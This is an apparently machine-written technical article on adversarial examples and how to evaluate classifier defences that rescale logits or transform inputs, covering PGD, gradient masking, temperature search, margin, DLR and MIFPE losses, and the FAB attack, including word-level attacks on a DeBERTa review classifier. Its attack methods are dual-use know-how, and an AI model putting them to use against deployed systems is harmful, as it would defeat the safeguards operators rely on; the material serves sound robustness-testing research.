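# Adversarial attacks that survive rescaled logits and transformed inputs, and how to test the defences that rely on them

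## Adversarial examples and the defences that rescale or transform

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are pictures, such as a panda overlaid with a faint pattern that makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows several more, including a picture of a washer that a classifier labelled a safe even after the picture was printed and photographed with a phone. Text classifiers have the same weakness.

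Some defences change the model itself, mostly by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples until the model labels them correctly. Others leave the trained classifier unchanged and rescale its output scores, alter its input, or do one of these at random. These defences take little computation, but many of them stop the standard attacks without making the model any harder to fool. Recognising when this has happened requires some knowledge of how a classifier computes its answer and how an attack uses that computation.

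### From picture to label

Most of a neural network classifier serves to turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers $h$, the features. The final layer holds one list of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, plus an offset $b_k$, and computes a raw score for the class, its logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

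The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and that class is the prediction.

A toy classifier has three classes, two features and all offsets at zero. A cat picture produces the features (1, 2). The weights are (1, 1) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, −0.5) for truck, so the logits are 3, 2 and 0. The table shows the resulting probabilities and how they change when all three logits are multiplied by the same positive factor, the logit scale.

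| Class | Logit | Probability at scale 0.1 | Probability at scale 1 | Probability at scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 37.8% | 70.5% | 99.995% |
| Dog | 2 | 34.2% | 25.9% | 0.005% |
| Truck | 0 | 28.0% | 3.5% | practically 0 |

The answer is "cat" in every column, and only the confidence changes, from barely better than a guess to near certainty. Adding a constant to all the logits, by contrast, would not change the probabilities.

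### The perturbation budget and the standard attack

Tests limit the attacker to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to the input, which is small enough that the true label stays the same. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and the model's new answer would not show a flaw in the model. Suppose the model correctly labels $x$ as $y$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines $x'$ as an adversarial example if the model gives it a class other than $y$, its distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, and it is still a valid input, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

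The most common distance for images is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this distance, a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The $\ell_2$ distance measures the total size of the change, and $\ell_0$ measures the number of pixels changed. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

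To search within the budget, an attack needs a number that rises as the model gets closer to a mistake. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

For the toy cat picture it is 0.35. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, raises this loss in small steps. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, write the standard $\ell_\infty$ version like this:

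$$x'_0 = x + \text{uniform noise in } [-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

$$x'_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_t + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x'_t, y))\big)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget $\epsilon$. At each step it backpropagates through the network to compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, whose sign at each pixel shows whether making that pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. Using only the sign, it moves every pixel by the same step size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Xu and colleagues use 20 steps with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The steps add up to five times the budget, so the attack has room to change direction.

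Suppose PGD shifts the toy picture's features from (1, 2) to (−0.5, 2). The logits become 1.5 for cat, 2 for dog and −1.5 for truck. The loss rises to 0.99, and the model classifies the picture as a dog with 61% confidence.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because some of those inputs may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. For that reason, Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence. It combines four attacks: two PGD variants that set their step size automatically, a white-box attack called FAB, and a query-based one called Square Attack.

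### What the attacker knows

PGD needs access to the model to compute gradients. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn, and this has become the usual convention.

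Many deployed models answer queries over a network and keep their weights private. If the service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging the input in many random directions, measuring how much the loss changes each time, and averaging the results. The attacker can also skip the gradient and keep any nudge that narrows the correct class's lead, as Square Attack does. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that Square Attack fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier on every picture with a budget of 0.05 (12.75/255), using 74 queries on average.

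A service that returns only the label reveals much less to an attacker than one that returns scores. Attacks in this setting usually start from a heavily altered input that the model already gets wrong, then shrink the alteration while keeping the answer wrong. Dashtbani and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of queries, compared with dozens for attacks that use scores.

In a transfer attack, an attacker with no access to the target model builds adversarial examples on their own model, and these often fool the target too.

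An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. The attack can still be black-box, because knowing the defence doesn't require knowing the model's weights. Dashtbani and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who knows that their defence is running and how it works, but who sees only scores and can send up to 10,000 queries.

### Four kinds of wrapper

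A defender can rescale a model's logits by multiplying or dividing them all by a constant. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately did this to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 88.96%, because rescaling doesn't change which logit is largest. Accuracy under one word-level attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, a gain they call an "illusion of robustness".

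Similar claims still appear. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports very large gains against gradient-based untargeted attacks from training with a high softmax temperature, the number by which the logits are divided. This case is less clear-cut because training with a different scale changes the weights, and Raina and colleagues themselves report some genuine robustness from a higher training temperature. But an unusual logit scale can disrupt exactly this kind of attack, so success against it is weak evidence of robustness.

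**Fixed preprocessing** applies the same function $g$ to every input before it reaches the classifier $f$, so the system computes $f(g(x))$, with $g(x)$ close to $x$. JPEG compression is a typical choice because it discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) attack a JPEG-based scheme by Liu and colleagues, among other defences, in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*.

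**Random preprocessing** alters the input differently on each query. In the standard example, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2018, the defence resizes the image by a random amount and pads its edges at random. A gradient that the attacker computes for one resizing and padding is then slightly wrong for the next.

**Random rescaling of returned scores.** Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the logits by a new random factor at every query, for example between 0.5 and 10. The toy classifier could then label the same cat picture "cat" with 55% confidence on one query and 99.995% on another. An attacker who compares scores before and after a nudge can no longer tell whether the nudge or the random factor caused the change. A wrapper can also distort scores without randomness. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*,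 choose the returned probabilities so that the slope an attacker infers from them points away from the true one, while the top class stays the same.

Which attackers a wrapper can hinder depends on whether it changes the classifier's inputs or its scores. Randomly rescaling the scores does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker who has the weights can compute the unscaled logits directly. Preprocessing changes the input before it reaches the classifier, so it affects every attacker, including one who transfers examples from another model.

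### Why they appeal, and gradient masking

Defences that rescale logits or transform inputs are attractive mostly because they avoid adversarial training, which is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with 85.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 48.49%. Dashtbani and colleagues trained the same architecture normally and got 95.53% clean accuracy. The training recipes differ, so the ten-point gap is only a rough guide to how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses.

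A defence that wraps a trained model needs no retraining. Rescaling the logits by a positive factor, fixed or random, cannot change the top class, so accuracy stays the same, though the confidence scores become less trustworthy. Altering the input usually lowers accuracy slightly. When Dashtbani and colleagues tested a rival defence that adds random noise to the input, accuracy fell by 0.11 to 3.95 percentage points on their three CIFAR-10 models.

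A wrapper can defeat an attack just by spoiling the information the attack relies on. This is called gradient masking, where the model's gradients become useless to attacks although adversarial examples still exist. OpenAI explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is changed to output only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture now changes nothing in the output, so the attack has no gradient to follow. But the model still gives every picture the same label as before, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. An attacker can train a substitute model that does have gradients and use it to build adversarial examples, which very often also work on the original.

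The toy classifier behaves the same way. Multiplying its logits by ten raises its confidence in "cat" to 99.995%, which makes the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish and leaves PGD with little gradient to follow. But the adversarial example with features (−0.5, 2) now has logits 15, 20 and −15, so the classifier still labels it "dog".

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attackers. They found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

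Masking means that the attack which failed was a poor test, though the model may still have some robustness. How much that matters also depends on what is claimed for the defence. A defence that is meant to withstand an attacker with full access has to survive attacks that get around the masking. If the claim is only that a query attack will need more queries, hiding information may be enough, provided the test counts the queries of an attacker who knows about the wrapper.

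### Three meanings of "scale invariance"

Papers on these attacks use the phrase for three unrelated properties, and a search for "scale-invariant attack" returns all of them.

Xu and colleagues use "scale invariance" to mean that their attack objective guides the attack in the same way whether the defender multiplies the logits by a thousandth or by a thousand. This is the kind of invariance that matters for a defence that rescales logits.

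Lin and colleagues multiplied every pixel value in 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a constant, which makes a picture darker or brighter, and found that the average loss of four networks hardly changed for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. Their attack uses this property of trained classifiers to make adversarial examples that transfer better, by averaging gradients over copies of the picture at full, half and quarter brightness and so on.

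In the remaining sense, "scale" means zoom, and the invariance is a property of the finished picture. An adversarial example is scale-invariant if it still fools the model after being enlarged, which ordinary adversarial examples do not. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post for OpenAI, shows a cat picture with a perturbation that makes Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, classify it as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top prediction again. Inception v3 normally takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so the enlargement adds little more than half a pixel across the whole image.

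A result like that can make input transformations look like a better defence than they are, because the attacker who made that picture had not planned for any zoom. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) found that a picture made with plain PGD fooled the classifier only at its original size, whereas one made by optimising the average effect over random zooms worked across the whole range from 1x to 5x.

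## Testing a model whose logits have been rescaled

Rescaling the logits can make PGD fail because the cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. Multiplying them by a large factor makes the gradient vanish, and multiplying them by a very small one makes it point towards too many classes at once.

### How scale spoils the cross-entropy gradient

The loss is $L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the second part with respect to a logit $z_k$ gives $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. The first part adds −1 when $k$ is the correct class. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

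$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

The first term pushes the correct class's logit down, and the others push each wrong class up in proportion to its probability. Because the probabilities add up to one, the same gradient can also take this form:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

In this form, each term reduces the gap between the correct class and one other class. The two forms are mathematically equal, but software normally computes the first, which is more vulnerable to rounding error.

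If the defender multiplies the logits by $c$, the gradient gains a factor $c$ in front and the probabilities change to $p_i^c$, the softmax of the scaled logits. The factor does not harm an attack that keeps only the gradient's sign, but the changed probabilities do.

Take the toy classifier with only two classes, cat with weights (1, 1) and dog with weights (0, 1), and a cat picture with features (5, 2). The logits are 7 and 2, a gap of 5. Suppose for simplicity that the attacker can change the features directly. Only lowering the first feature helps, since the second adds the same amount to both logits. This is what 32-bit arithmetic makes of the gradient:

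| Factor | Scaled gap | Correct-class term, $p_y - 1$ | Dog's probability | Gradient for the two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 | (−0.0067, 0) |
| 4 | 20 | 0 (exact value −2 × 10⁻⁹) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | (0, 8 × 10⁻⁹) |
| 25 | 125 | 0 (exact value −5 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | 0 (exact value 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | (0, 0) |

At factor 1 the gradient is small but correct. At factor 4 dog's probability can still be stored, but cat's is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1, which in 32-bit arithmetic starts at a scaled gap of about 17. The correct-class term of the gradient then disappears. The remaining term raises dog's logit through the second feature, which raises cat's logit by the same amount, so the gap stays at 5 however many steps PGD takes. The steps are still full-sized, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is the same for 8 × 10⁻⁹ as for 8. At factor 25 dog's probability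 also rounds to 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

A very small factor causes a different problem, which appears only with three or more classes. The original toy picture had logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. In the second form of the gradient, dog gets 88% of the weight at factor 1, 55% at factor 0.1 and almost exactly half at factor 0.001. At 0.001, the attack pushes almost equally towards dog and truck, even though truck's logit is three times as far below cat's as dog's is. On a model with 1,000 classes, the nearest rival would get about a thousandth of the weight, and most of the rest would go to classes the attack has no realistic chance of reaching.

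Trained models can have very small or very large gaps between their logits even when nobody has deliberately rescaled them. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) plotted the gap between the two largest logits for three defended CIFAR-10 models. The gaps were below 1 in one model and below 10 in another, but reached the thousands in the third, which Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019.

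Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on that third model, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the logits undivided, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits was enough to make it work. In their main evaluation, the model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs, 79.67% under their cross-entropy version of PGD, and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Testing with cross-entropy PGD alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness by about a factor of two. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, close to the AutoAttack result.

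Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, produces oversized logits by design. It trains one network at a high softmax temperature (a temperature of 20 is a logit scale of 1/20), trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at temperature 1. The second network learned logits suited to division by the high temperature, so without that division they are many times too large when they reach the softmax. Croce and Hein credit the observation of the vanishing gradient to Carlini and Wagner, who published *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* in 2016.

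A tester can handle rescaled logits in four main ways, and the choice depends mostly on the attack code. If the code uses probabilities and would be hard to rewrite, as with most attacks on text, the simplest fix is to search for a better temperature and leave the attack unchanged. With PGD and full access to the model, it is easier to replace the cross-entropy loss with the logit margin or the difference of logits ratio. The fourth option is the FAB attack, which searches for the nearest decision boundary and doesn't use a loss. The four methods fail on different models, so a careful test uses more than one.

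### Searching for a temperature

The tester is free to choose a temperature for the attack, whatever temperature the defender uses. Raina and colleagues do it in this order:

1. Collect the model's logits on a set of labelled clean inputs.
2. Find the temperature $T$ that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood, by minimising $-\sum_i \log p_{y_i}$ with the logits divided by $T$.
3. Run the attack on the model with its logits divided by $T$.
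4. Feed the resulting examples to the original model, and count the errors there.

The last step keeps the test fair, since the examples have to fool the model as the defender serves it.

This calibration uses only clean inputs, so the temperature it finds may not be the best one for an attack. Raina and colleagues therefore also searched directly for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy under attack, running DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, on a validation set at different temperatures. Accuracy falls and then rises as the temperature changes, so a standard one-dimensional search finds the minimum in few trials, though each trial requires running the full attack.

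They tested both methods on three versions of their film-review classifier, a DeBERTa language model. The first had a very low temperature, which made it overconfident. The second had a very high temperature, which kept its confidence within 0.0001 percentage points of 50%. The third was trained with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training not designed to distort confidence. The table shows accuracy under DeepWordBug and under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words.

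| Model | Attack | Attacked as served | After calibration | After direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | TextFooler | 17.82% | | |
| Ordinary | DeepWordBug | 20.11% | | |
| Overconfident | TextFooler | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% |
| Overconfident | DeepWordBug | 65.60% | 21.64% | 21.06% |
| Underconfident | TextFooler | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% |
| Underconfident | DeepWordBug | 32.18% | 31.52% | 21.98% |
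| DDi-AT | TextFooler | 56.54% | 18.36% | 18.88% |
| DDi-AT | DeepWordBug | 66.73% | 22.89% | 22.28% |

Changing the temperature alone tripled the accuracy under TextFooler, but recalibration removed all of that gain. Under DeepWordBug, 1.5 of the 45.5 points gained remained after recalibration, which is about the size of the spread between runs. These word and character attacks follow changes in the predicted probabilities, which are almost invisible when the model is 99.98% confident in nearly every prediction.

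The DDi-AT result is the more worrying one because it was accidental, and a team could easily publish a result like it in good faith. Raina and colleagues traced it to a step in the training code that normalises gradients. When they added the same step to ordinary training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 47.22%, and calibration brought it back down to 18.79%.

Calibration failed on the underconfident model. Raina and colleagues suggest this is because such a model needs a temperature between 0 and 1, a narrow range for gradient descent to search, whereas an overconfident model can use any temperature above 1. Searching over the logarithm of the temperature would make the two ranges equally wide. Raina and colleagues also attacked the DDi-AT model with adversarial examples made on the ordinary model. These lowered its accuracy, but less than changing the temperature did.

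Some of the benefit of training at a high temperature remains after calibration. With a training temperature of 200 and the normalising step, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, against 18.79% for the same recipe at temperature 1. Clean accuracy fell by one point. Raina and colleagues think the training pushes the logits of different classes further apart relative to what an attack can change. The evidence is decent, since the gain appeared under all four attacks they tried, but the spread across runs was large (4.57 points for the TextFooler figure), and they measured the gain only after calibration, not after the direct search.

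On image models, a search also has to try scaling the logits both up and down. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, by Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), examines a training method called GAIRAT. During training, GAIRAT counts how many PGD steps it takes to change each picture's label and gives more weight to pictures that need fewer steps. Its developers reported 53.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, seven points above ordinary adversarial training.

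Hitaj and colleagues retrained a GAIRAT model and multiplied its logits by factors between 0.01 and 100 during the attack. Accuracy was lowest at a factor of 10. They compared the GAIRAT model with ordinary adversarial training and a gentler variant called friendly adversarial training. All figures are for a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| Training method | 20-step PGD, as reported | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 |
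|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT lost its lead over ordinary adversarial training but kept a good deal of robustness. A stronger version of the attack, with 40 steps and five random restarts, gave almost the same figure, 43.27%. Longer attacks at the original scale would not have exposed the problem, since Hitaj and colleagues report that 200 very fine steps hardly lowered the accuracy.

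Their result is more convincing than their explanation, which is that the larger factor restores vanished gradients. They cite Croce and Hein's experiment on the model by Atzmon and colleagues, but Croce and Hein restored the gradients there by dividing the logits, and multiplying them would have made the problem worse. It seems more likely that GAIRAT leaves the logits too close together, so that cross-entropy pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once, and that multiplying them by 10 makes the attack concentrate on the nearest wrong class.

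The same factor made the attack much weaker on the other two models, so always multiplying by ten does not work. A tester should instead try a wide range of factors, including 1, and count an image as broken if the attack succeeds with any of them. This test assumes that the model's scale is fixed. A service that draws a new factor for every query, like the one Dashtbani and colleagues described in 2026, needs a different kind of test.

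### The logit margin and the difference of logits ratio

The logit margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, leaves out the softmax:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. It contains no exponentials, so it doesn't saturate. In the two-class example, its gradient is (−1, 0), (−4, 0) and (−25, 0) when the logits are multiplied by 1, 4 and 25, which is the right direction in each case.

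Croce and Hein point out that the margin loss still changes with the scale of the logits, and that an extreme factor could in principle mask its gradient too. This hardly matters for standard PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. The defender's positive factor multiplies the whole gradient without changing those signs, so PGD with the margin loss takes the same steps at every scale until the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to represent. The same is true of $\ell_2$ attacks that divide the gradient by its length. The factor does matter to an attack that steps by the raw gradient, or one that adds the margin to another quantity, such as the size of the perturbation, with a fixed weight.

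Croce and Hein's own proposal, the difference of logits ratio or DLR loss, divides the margin by another difference of logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\text{margin}}}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, and the value stays the same. For the three-class toy picture, before and after PGD turned it into a "dog", the losses are:

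| Loss | Clean picture | Clean picture, logits × 10 | Adversarial picture | Adversarial picture, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 5.01 |
| Logit margin | −1 | −10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| DLR | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would be −1 on every correctly classified picture and its gradient would be zero. DLR therefore needs at least three classes and cannot be used on a two-class model such as the film-review classifier.

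Inside PGD, DLR differs from the margin loss because its denominator changes the direction of the steps. Scale invariance can't distinguish the two if sign steps already make the margin loss scale-invariant. Croce and Hein intended the change in direction, which they say favours points where the second-highest logit is close to the highest and well above the third, making a change of label more likely.

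It also has a drawback, because the attack can raise the DLR loss by lowering the third class's logit, which doesn't bring the model closer to a mistake. For the clean toy picture, the margin gradient is (−1, 0) and the DLR gradient is (−0.33, 0.17). The 0.17 comes entirely from lowering the "truck" logit. PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, so it would move the second feature as far as the first, even though moving the second doesn't help cause a mistake.

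Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models. With Auto-PGD, their version of PGD that sets its own step size, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR. When they compared the best run for each loss, the margin was as much as 21 points worse than DLR on one model and never more than 5 points better.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) got a different ranking in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 15 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, and the margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all of them. The difference was mostly below one percentage point, but reached five on the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Plain cross-entropy beat both losses on three models. DLR is perhaps best used to guard against the margin loss's occasional bad failures,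 and neither loss is a safe replacement for cross-entropy on a model whose logits have an ordinary scale.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$L_{\text{targeted}} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The targeted DLR attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, and requires at least four classes. Targeting can make much more difference than the choice between margin and DLR. On a model by Zhang and Xu, the untargeted version with five random restarts left 49.40% robust accuracy, and the targeted version left 37.54%. Across Croce and Hein's deterministic models, the targeted version was always less than 12 points behind the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, while the cross-entropy attack was 89 points behind in its worst case.

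### The FAB attack

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, gets rid of the scale by another route. PGD looks for any mistake within a fixed budget, whereas FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built it around an estimate of the distance to the boundary between the correct class $y$ and each rival $l$:

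$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_y \rVert}$$

The estimate treats the network as linear around the current point. The length in the denominator is the ordinary length if the attack measures perturbations in $\ell_2$, and the sum of the absolute values if it uses $\ell_\infty$. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the estimate stays the same. In the three-class toy picture, again letting the attacker change the features directly, the distance to the dog boundary is 1/1 = 1 and the distance to the truck boundary is 3/1.5 = 2. After multiplication they are 10/10 and 30/15, so FAB moves toward "dog" in both cases.

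At each step, FAB finds the nearest estimated boundary and projects both the current point and the original picture onto it. It then moves slightly past a weighted average of the two projections, to cross the boundary while staying close to the original. If the new point fools the model, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, looking for a smaller perturbation. It finishes with a short search along the line between the original and the best point found. Croce and Hein prove that the output is the same for a classifier $f$, for $\alpha f$ with any positive $\alpha$, and for $f + \beta$ with any constant $\beta$. In practice, finite numerical precision can still cause errors, but only at much more extreme scales than with cross-entropy, because FAB never takes an exponential.

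They demonstrated the difference on a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss but without adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues had claimed 31.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, measured by running PGD on their own loss.

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 1/10 of the budget | 90.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 1/2 of the budget | 90.2% |
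| PGD, cross-entropy, logits divided by a million | 1/10 of the budget | 12.9% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, logits divided by a million | 1/2 of the budget | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none needed | 0.3% |

Tuning the step size made no difference until the logit scale was right, and then it lowered the model's accuracy under attack by another ten points. A tester who tunes the step size first could easily conclude that it doesn't matter.

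FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each step, so its computation grows with the number of classes. For models with many classes, Croce and Hein use a targeted version that considers one target class at a time. Gradients can also be useless for reasons other than the scale of the logits. In the AutoAttack evaluation, FAB found no adversarial examples on a model by Xiao and colleagues, so its accuracy stayed at 79.28%, the same as on clean inputs. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

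### Rounding errors and later loss functions

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and looked for the logit scale at which it works best. They started from the point where the runner-up class's probability becomes too small to store, which happens when the gap between the two largest logits exceeds 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. A gap of 5 reaches these limits when the logits are multiplied by about 3.3, 21 and 149.

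Below the limit the gradient survives with a rounding error. To see how much it matters, Yu and Xu rescaled the logits at every step of PGD so that the gap always had the same value $T$, and repeated the attack for many values of $T$. Both the rounding error and the measured robust accuracy were lowest when $T$ was around 1, and both rose on either side. Their loss, which they call MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is therefore cross-entropy with the gap set to 1:

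$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = L_{\text{CE}}\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$$

Any factor by which the defender multiplies the logits also multiplies $\Delta$, so it cancels out. An implementation has to treat $\Delta$ as a constant ("detach" it) when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the scaled gap would be 1 for every input and its gradient would be zero.

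MIFPE has an advantage over the margin and DLR losses because it still uses every logit. Yu and Xu tested how much this helps by limiting the number of logits that could contribute to the gradient. The attack became stronger as they allowed more logits.

Rounding may not explain the whole pattern. Yu and Xu repeated the experiment in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. Higher precision moved the point at which the attack broke down completely, but below that point the curves looked much alike, and standard PGD measured almost the same robustness at all three precisions. They conclude that the extra precision isn't worthwhile. But if rounding were the main problem at moderate scales, 64-bit arithmetic should have largely solved it. Changing $T$ also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes, and that effect is the same at any precision. Yu and Xu accept that floating-point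 errors are only one reason attacks fail.

The MIFPE loss works well. In the 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD left the model by Atzmon and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 79.12% using cross-entropy and 40.15% using MIFPE. AutoAttack, with at least 4,900 steps, gave 39.77%. On most of the ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was about two to three points lower with MIFPE than with cross-entropy, and within half a point of the AutoAttack result. Cross-entropy therefore slightly overstates robustness even when the logits have not been deliberately rescaled.

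The 2025 paper's own contribution is T-MIFPE, which replaces the fixed gap of 1 with a value $t^*$ that it recalculates before each step. It picks the value that makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the worst rounding error. For a correctly classified input this means maximising

$$g(t) = c\,(1 - p^c_{\pi_1}), \qquad c = \frac{t}{\Delta}$$

With two classes, the best value for the rescaled gap is about 1.28 whatever the original gap, close to the value Yu and Xu found by trial. In the example with a gap of 5, this corresponds to a factor of 0.26, which makes the gradient about eight times as large as at a factor of 1.

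T-MIFPE improves very little on MIFPE in practice. It was never more than 0.19 points better on the 15 CIFAR-10 models, and it was slightly worse on two ImageNet models. Yu and colleagues ran everything with a single random seed, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little. On one CIFAR-10 model, trained with a method called MMA, T-MIFPE left accuracy at 47.05%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. Something other than the scale of the logits caused that seven-point gap. In 2022, Xu and colleagues had tried a different approach, using an objective based on angles instead of logits.

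All these remedies act on the final logits, so they can't restore a gradient that is lost deeper inside the network. Vision transformers, a widely used type of image model, also apply a softmax inside each attention block to set how strongly each part of the picture influences the others. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, report that these inner softmaxes can underflow too, and that this weakens PGD and even the Carlini–Wagner attack.

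Jain and Dutta's remedy is to adjust the scaling factors in front of the inner softmaxes. They tune these factors on the training data, after adversarial training, and fix them before the attacker receives the model. They report that using the same idea during adversarial training improved on existing methods by 1.3 to 3.5% on CIFAR-10. Rescaling inside the network, unlike rescaling the final logits, can change the model's predictions, so when a tester uses this remedy, examples made on the adjusted model count only if they also fool the original.

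## Using angles instead of logits to guide the attack

The DLR and MIFPE losses divide out the scale of the logits. SI-PGD, an attack that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead uses the features and weights from which the final layer computes the logits. It compares only their directions, which rescaling cannot change.

### The cosine objective

The features $h$ and the weights $w_k$ of each class are lists of numbers, so geometrically they are arrows. Their product is the length of one times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between them, which makes the logit

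$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

Multiplying all the logits by ten is the same as making every weight arrow and every offset ten times as large. The angles stay as they were. SI-PGD drops both lengths and the offset, multiplies the cosine by a constant $s$, and applies cross-entropy to the result:

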